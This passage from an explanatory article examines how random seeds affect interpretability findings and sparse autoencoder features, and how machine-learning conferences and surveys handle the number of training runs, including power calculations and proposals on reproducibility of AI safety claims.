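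So did all the seeds learn the same mechanism? Trott distinguishes five things that the question could mean:

- Function: the parts do the same job.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
- Position: they sit in the same place, either exactly or relative to the network's depth.
- Relation: they connect to other parts in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or the internal activity.

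The Pythia heads match well across seeds in how they develop, but only loosely in position. Trott considers matching function the minimum requirement. Requiring the exact same position would be unreasonable, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A researcher who finds that head 2 in layer 3 of one model attends to the adjective should therefore look for any head in another model that does the same, rather than checking only head 2 in layer 3.

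The evidence that these heads share a function is weaker. For 1-back heads, Trott measured where attention went, not what the heads contributed to predictions. Rivière and Trott disabled two heads in the main release of the smallest model, which originally explained only 15% of the variance in the human ratings. Disabling them, singly or together, removed a share of that original score 21 percentage points larger than disabling other heads in the same layer did. But they did not repeat this in the other seeds, so the heads in layer 4 may or may not serve the same function.

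### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Retraining only the interpretability tool can change an explanation too. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the list of numbers **h** that describes a model's activity at one point and computes

**z** = σ(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

**ĥ** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d

The function σ sets most entries of **z** to zero, and the few nonzero entries are the active features. A feature's row in the encoder matrix *W*ₑ controls when it is active, and its column in the decoder matrix *W*_d is the direction it adds to the reconstruction **ĥ**. The autoencoder is trained to make **ĥ** close to **h**.

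Some researchers hoped that SAEs would yield a complete list of a model's features, which might let them check, for example, that a model will never lie. That hope depends on there being one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activity in the same order, changing only the SAEs' initial weights.

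Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them first.

1. They computed the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
2. The Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors.
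4. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

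Many unmatched features look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature's assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed unrelated. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another would find.

Researchers can also mistake the effect of a shared seed for a real finding. One group reported that features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models matched well. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the public collection had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match.

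### Do the unstable features matter?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the main experiment, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable.

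These numbers look much better than 30%, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors and used a smaller SAE on a smaller model.

SAE design also mattered. A ReLU SAE limits activity with a penalty during training, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

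| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were worse. JumpReLU matched the reconstruction quality of the larger TopK setting with about a third as many unstable features, but it had more features active at once. More training reduced the instability in the main TopK setting, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

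Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and this still damaged GPT-2's predictions much less. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. These results are reassuring about the average feature, but a safety researcher could want to monitor a feature that is rarely active and so hardly affects average prediction error.

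Their second argument is that the unstable features of one SAE rarely reappear individually in another, but together they occupy much the same subspace of the model's activity. Different sets of features can describe the same subspace, just as two people can correctly describe positions on a sheet of paper using axes turned at different angles. In an artificial example with 32 dimensions, the researchers created 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

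In GPT-2, however, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. They are therefore much less confined than features restricted to a plane in 32 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results support this mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable feature.

They also show that retraining SAEs with another seed can reveal a failure that isn't visible from the explanations alone. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the features could still get high scores for interpretability, but few of them reappeared with another seed.

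All these counts treat two features as the same if they point in nearly the same direction. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether they also do the same thing. Li worked with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, removing a feature from the activity and, separately, its match from an SAE with another seed. If the first removal changes the model's output by δ and the second by δ′, the error is

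ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first change.

In three settings with different models, layers or SAE sizes, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches at random, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so chance doesn't explain these results. But a similarity above 0.7 didn't guarantee the same effect. Among pairs with both encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7, 41%, 21% and 11% failed in the three settings. No pair below that level passed. If language models behave similarly, counts based on a threshold of 0.7 overstate how many features have the same effect across seeds.

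Li's results also suggest that a shared subspace is of limited use for reproducing one SAE's features with another's. If two SAEs had merely chosen different axes for the same space, a combination of features from the second should often reproduce the effect of one feature from the first. Li fitted weighted combinations of all the second SAE's features, but few additional pairs passed. In the setting with the most passes, the number of passing pairs rose from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. Among the weakly matched pairs, at most 11 passed in any setting. One possible reason is that features can add up to the right direction and still be active on the wrong parts of an image.

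## How many runs researchers are asked to report, and how many do

Pretraining BERT 25 times or training 96 sparse autoencoders makes sense when researchers want to measure variation between runs. Most papers have another purpose, and their authors decide how many runs to report based partly on what conferences ask for.

### What the conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper submitted in 2026 to include a checklist, and papers without one faced rejection before review. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors may answer yes if the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also state the "factors of variability" that the error bars capture, such as the initial weights, the split between training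 and test data, or the whole run.

NeurIPS doesn't require authors to retrain a model to answer its question about error bars. They can answer yes if they report an interval that reflects only the choice of test questions, as long as they say so. They can also answer no if they give a reason, and NeurIPS suggests the reason that error bars would take too much computation. In a separate question about limitations, NeurIPS encourages authors to discuss the scope of their claims if they did only "a few runs".

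The question used to refer more directly to seeds. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) gives the question's 2023 example as error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". The guidance on factors of variability was added in 2024. Recht thinks it is good to check whether a result is stable, but calls the growing rules "statistics creep". Joelle Pineau's older *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* is shorter but more specific on one point. It includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs, so readers can see whether researchers retrained a model or only retested it.

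ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by conferences on language processing, has its own *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Authors should make clear whether each result comes from a single run, the average of several seeds or the best of them. A single run is acceptable if they say so, and answering no to a checklist question isn't grounds for rejection.

Two other large conferences ask for less. ICLR's 2027 guidelines recommend a paragraph on reproducibility but don't require one, and they have no rule on seeds or error bars. In its 2026 instructions, ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers reproducibility when choosing papers, but doesn't mention the number of runs. Its reviewers must judge whether experiments are "well-designed", so they decide how many runs are enough. ICML's *Paper Writing Best Practices*, from 2022, suggested that authors report the number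 of runs and a measure of variation.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A fixed minimum would suit some comparisons and not others, as a short calculation shows. Let *s* be the between-run spread, and suppose that it is the same for two training procedures and that scores roughly follow a bell curve. If someone trains one model with each procedure, the variances add, so the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Even if the procedures are equally good on average, 95% of such gaps will be as large as

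1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.77 × *s*

or smaller. Two single runs therefore have to differ by more than 2.77 times the spread before the difference stands out from seed noise. In the invented example of five misbehaving models, the spread was 15.8 percentage points, so two single models would have to differ by 44 points.

With several runs per procedure, researchers can detect smaller differences. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects a real difference of size *d*. The number of runs needed for each procedure is then about

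*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each procedure needs 16 runs if the effect is as large as the spread, four if it is twice as large, and 63 if it is half as large.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) applied this reasoning to speech recognition. They fine-tuned a released speech model six times, changing only the seed, and measured how many words each version got wrong for different groups of speakers. One of their fairness measures is the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. They calculated how many runs it would take to detect a difference of 0.5 in this ratio.

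| Speakers grouped by | Spread between runs | Gap needed between two single runs | Runs per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Accent | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

The same measure on the same six models needs 5 runs for ethnicity and 94 for accent. Testing on more speech wouldn't much reduce the number of runs needed for accent. When the researchers enlarged the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for sampling error became nine times narrower, but the spread between runs only fell from 1.273 to 1.219.

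The ratio for accents also closely tracked the models' overall error rate on that collection of speech (a correlation of 0.94), so much of its spread arose because some runs did worse on unfamiliar recordings in general. The six models' error rates differed by 8.57 percentage points on those recordings, but by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings of the kind they had trained on.

Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the required numbers of runs are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. They read the 94 as "more than anyone will train". The usual 95% interval for a spread estimated from six runs supports the warning. It would put the required number of runs between 2 and 27 for ethnicity, and between 33 and about 500 for accent.

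The formula also treats the spread as known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same runs they are comparing, the number needed rises from 5 to about 6. For another fairness measure, the formula gives one run per condition, which is enough only if somebody has already measured the spread, because researchers can't estimate it from one run.

The number of runs needed may also change from one experiment to the next. After the researchers roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the number needed for ethnicity fell from five to one. Seeds also mattered less overall. Changing the seed affected the fairness measures more than changing how heavily the model compressed the sound in 23 of 30 comparisons with the smaller dataset, but in only 6 with the larger one.

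A statistical test can also find a difference that doesn't exist. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two reinforcement learning algorithms with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, although the two performed equally well. With a 5% threshold, this happens in about one of every 20 comparisons between equal algorithms. Larger samples don't reduce that rate, but repeating a surprising result with new seeds would usually expose the error. The paper also cites an earlier review of work in the field, which found no paper that used more than five seeds and some that averaged only their best runs.

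### A count of 85 articles

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, counted how authors in language processing used seeds. In June 2021, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field's papers, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". The search page showed at most 100 results. Bethard removed the irrelevant ones, read the remaining 85, which were published between 2015 and 2021, and put each in a single category.

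| What the authors did with seeds | Articles | Bethard's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained several models and kept the best | 12 | Safe |
| Combined several models into one system | 13 | Safe |
| Measured how much the seed affects results | 12 | Safe |
| Used one fixed seed | 24 | Risky |
| Compared methods by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

Bethard called 48 of the 85 articles (56%) risky and saw no improvement over the years. The articles came from a search engine, not a random sample, and the search couldn't find articles that never mentioned a seed. Bethard suspects that most of those used a single seed, which would make the true share of single-seed papers higher.

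The 56% also depends on a disputed judgement about the last category. Bethard argues that varying only the seed can't show which method can produce the best model, or which method is better in general. For the first question, Bethard says researchers should tune the seed like any other setting, because most models from untuned runs are worse than they could be. For the second, Bethard says they should vary all the settings, such as the learning rate, because runs that differ only in seed are a small and biased sample of what the method can produce.

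Bethard criticises a practice that other researchers had recommended. In 2017, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych reran two systems with many seeds and found a significant difference between the two sets of scores. A year later, Matt Crane argued that authors should report results from a range of seeds instead of a single score, because this makes comparisons fairer. Anyone who agrees with them would count only the 24 articles (28%) with a fixed seed as risky.

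Both sides have a point, because they have different claims in mind. If one method beats another across 20 seeds at a single learning rate, the order could still reverse at another, so Bethard is right that the result doesn't settle which method is better in general. But a safety researcher who asks how often a particular fine-tuning recipe produces a harmful model has already fixed the settings, so varying only the seed is the right experiment. Bethard would count that as measuring sensitivity to the seed, which is on the safe list.

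Keeping the best of several models, which is also on the safe list, is a sensible way to build a product. It would be misleading here because the best of ten seeds doesn't show what the training procedure usually produces. A researcher who trained ten models and published only the lowest rate of misbehaviour would make the procedure look safer than it is.

Bethard's count stops in 2021 and covers language processing in general, so it can't supply a current rate for interpretability or safety papers. For fairness in speech recognition, Ginjala and colleagues describe one trained system per configuration as the convention and cite eight papers, but they didn't survey the field systematically. Researchers could now make a better count, because NeurIPS publishes completed checklists with accepted papers, and conferences using ACL Rolling Review began to do so in 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP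 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). The researchers would still have to read the papers, because an author can truthfully report error bars on a checklist without having retrained a model.

### Repetitions that retrain no language model

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, report their main experiments with five seeds. They tested whether an interpretability tool built for one language model also works in another. One such tool is a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model decline requests when researchers add it. The team fitted a map between the internal activity of two models and used it to transfer the direction from one to the other. For each seed, they redrew the prompts that define the tool, some of the data for fitting the map, and the random directions used as controls.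 They used the same 11 released language models for every seed.

The paper's five seeds show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prompts, but not whether the direction would carry over equally well to a model its developer had trained again. The paper lists exactly what each seed redraws, so a careful reader can work this out, but someone who sees only "five seeds" in a summary could easily assume they show more.

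In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer is correct, using 11 released models. They divided the questions into five parts and trained the probe five times, leaving out a different part each time to test it on. The scores have a margin, such as 0.94 ± 0.02 for one model with 7 billion parameters. That margin can't include variation from pretraining, because there was only one copy of each language model.

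These are reasonable designs for studying existing models, and testing a variety of models partly makes up for not retraining them. Armstrong and colleagues tested 110 pairings of models from five families, so their overall finding is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But if a tool fails on a particular model, their design can't show whether the seed, the data or the architecture caused the failure.

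### When retraining is unaffordable

A rule that every paper must report, say, five training runs would be too strict for some papers and too lenient for others. Repeated pretraining is expensive even for a model as small as BERT, and current models need far more computation. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model whose data and code are secret. Claims about one deployed model don't need extra training runs. Where seeds matter, five runs may be enough for one measurement and far too few for another, as the speech study shows.

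Cost is a weaker reason for doing few runs when only the last stage of training has to be repeated. Ginjala and colleagues kept most of their speech model frozen and trained about 53 million parameters, using one graphics processor per run. They started every run from the same released weights, so the seed could change little more than the data order and the dropout. They say their results therefore apply only to adapting that model. Repeating this stage can't measure variation from pretraining, but it is the right stage to repeat for the many safety claims about what a fine-tuning recipe does to a given model.

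Researchers can check claims about pretraining on models that others have already trained with several seeds, such as the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias. Someone who finds a mechanism in a large model could easily look for it in all ten PolyPythias runs of one size. But the largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million parameters, so this check can't test behaviour that appears only in bigger models. Even if small models share the mechanism, its stability across their seeds is only indirect evidence about the large model.

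Otherwise, researchers can narrow the claim from the training procedure to the released model, which requires no extra training runs. NeurIPS already asks that claims reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise, so a reviewer could object to the broader claim without any new rule about seeds.

A proposal from May 2026 would make such narrowing compulsory for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough or that its developer has dealt adequately with a risk. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that these claims have serious consequences but are often among the hardest to check, because developers withhold the prompts, scoring rules or models involved.

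Under their proposal, authors would list each such claim with its scope and the materials needed to evaluate it. They would normally publish those materials, but could show them to a confidential panel instead if publication were dangerous. If they could do neither, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but the authors could not use it as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

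The authors would also have to state any uncertainty that comes from limited access, changes to the checkpoint, changes in deployment, the way they prompted the model, or differences between test and real use. The training seed isn't on that list. Leaving it out is reasonable for many of the claims, since "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", one of the paper's examples, is about a single checkpoint. But the seed matters for another example, that training on human feedback reduces toxic outputs by 80%, because as worded it is a claim about a training method. For claims of this kind, Vishwarupe and colleagues list the training configuration, the reward model (which scores answers during training) and the starting checkpoint among the materials needed. Another team could use these to repeat the training with new seeds, if it could afford the runs.
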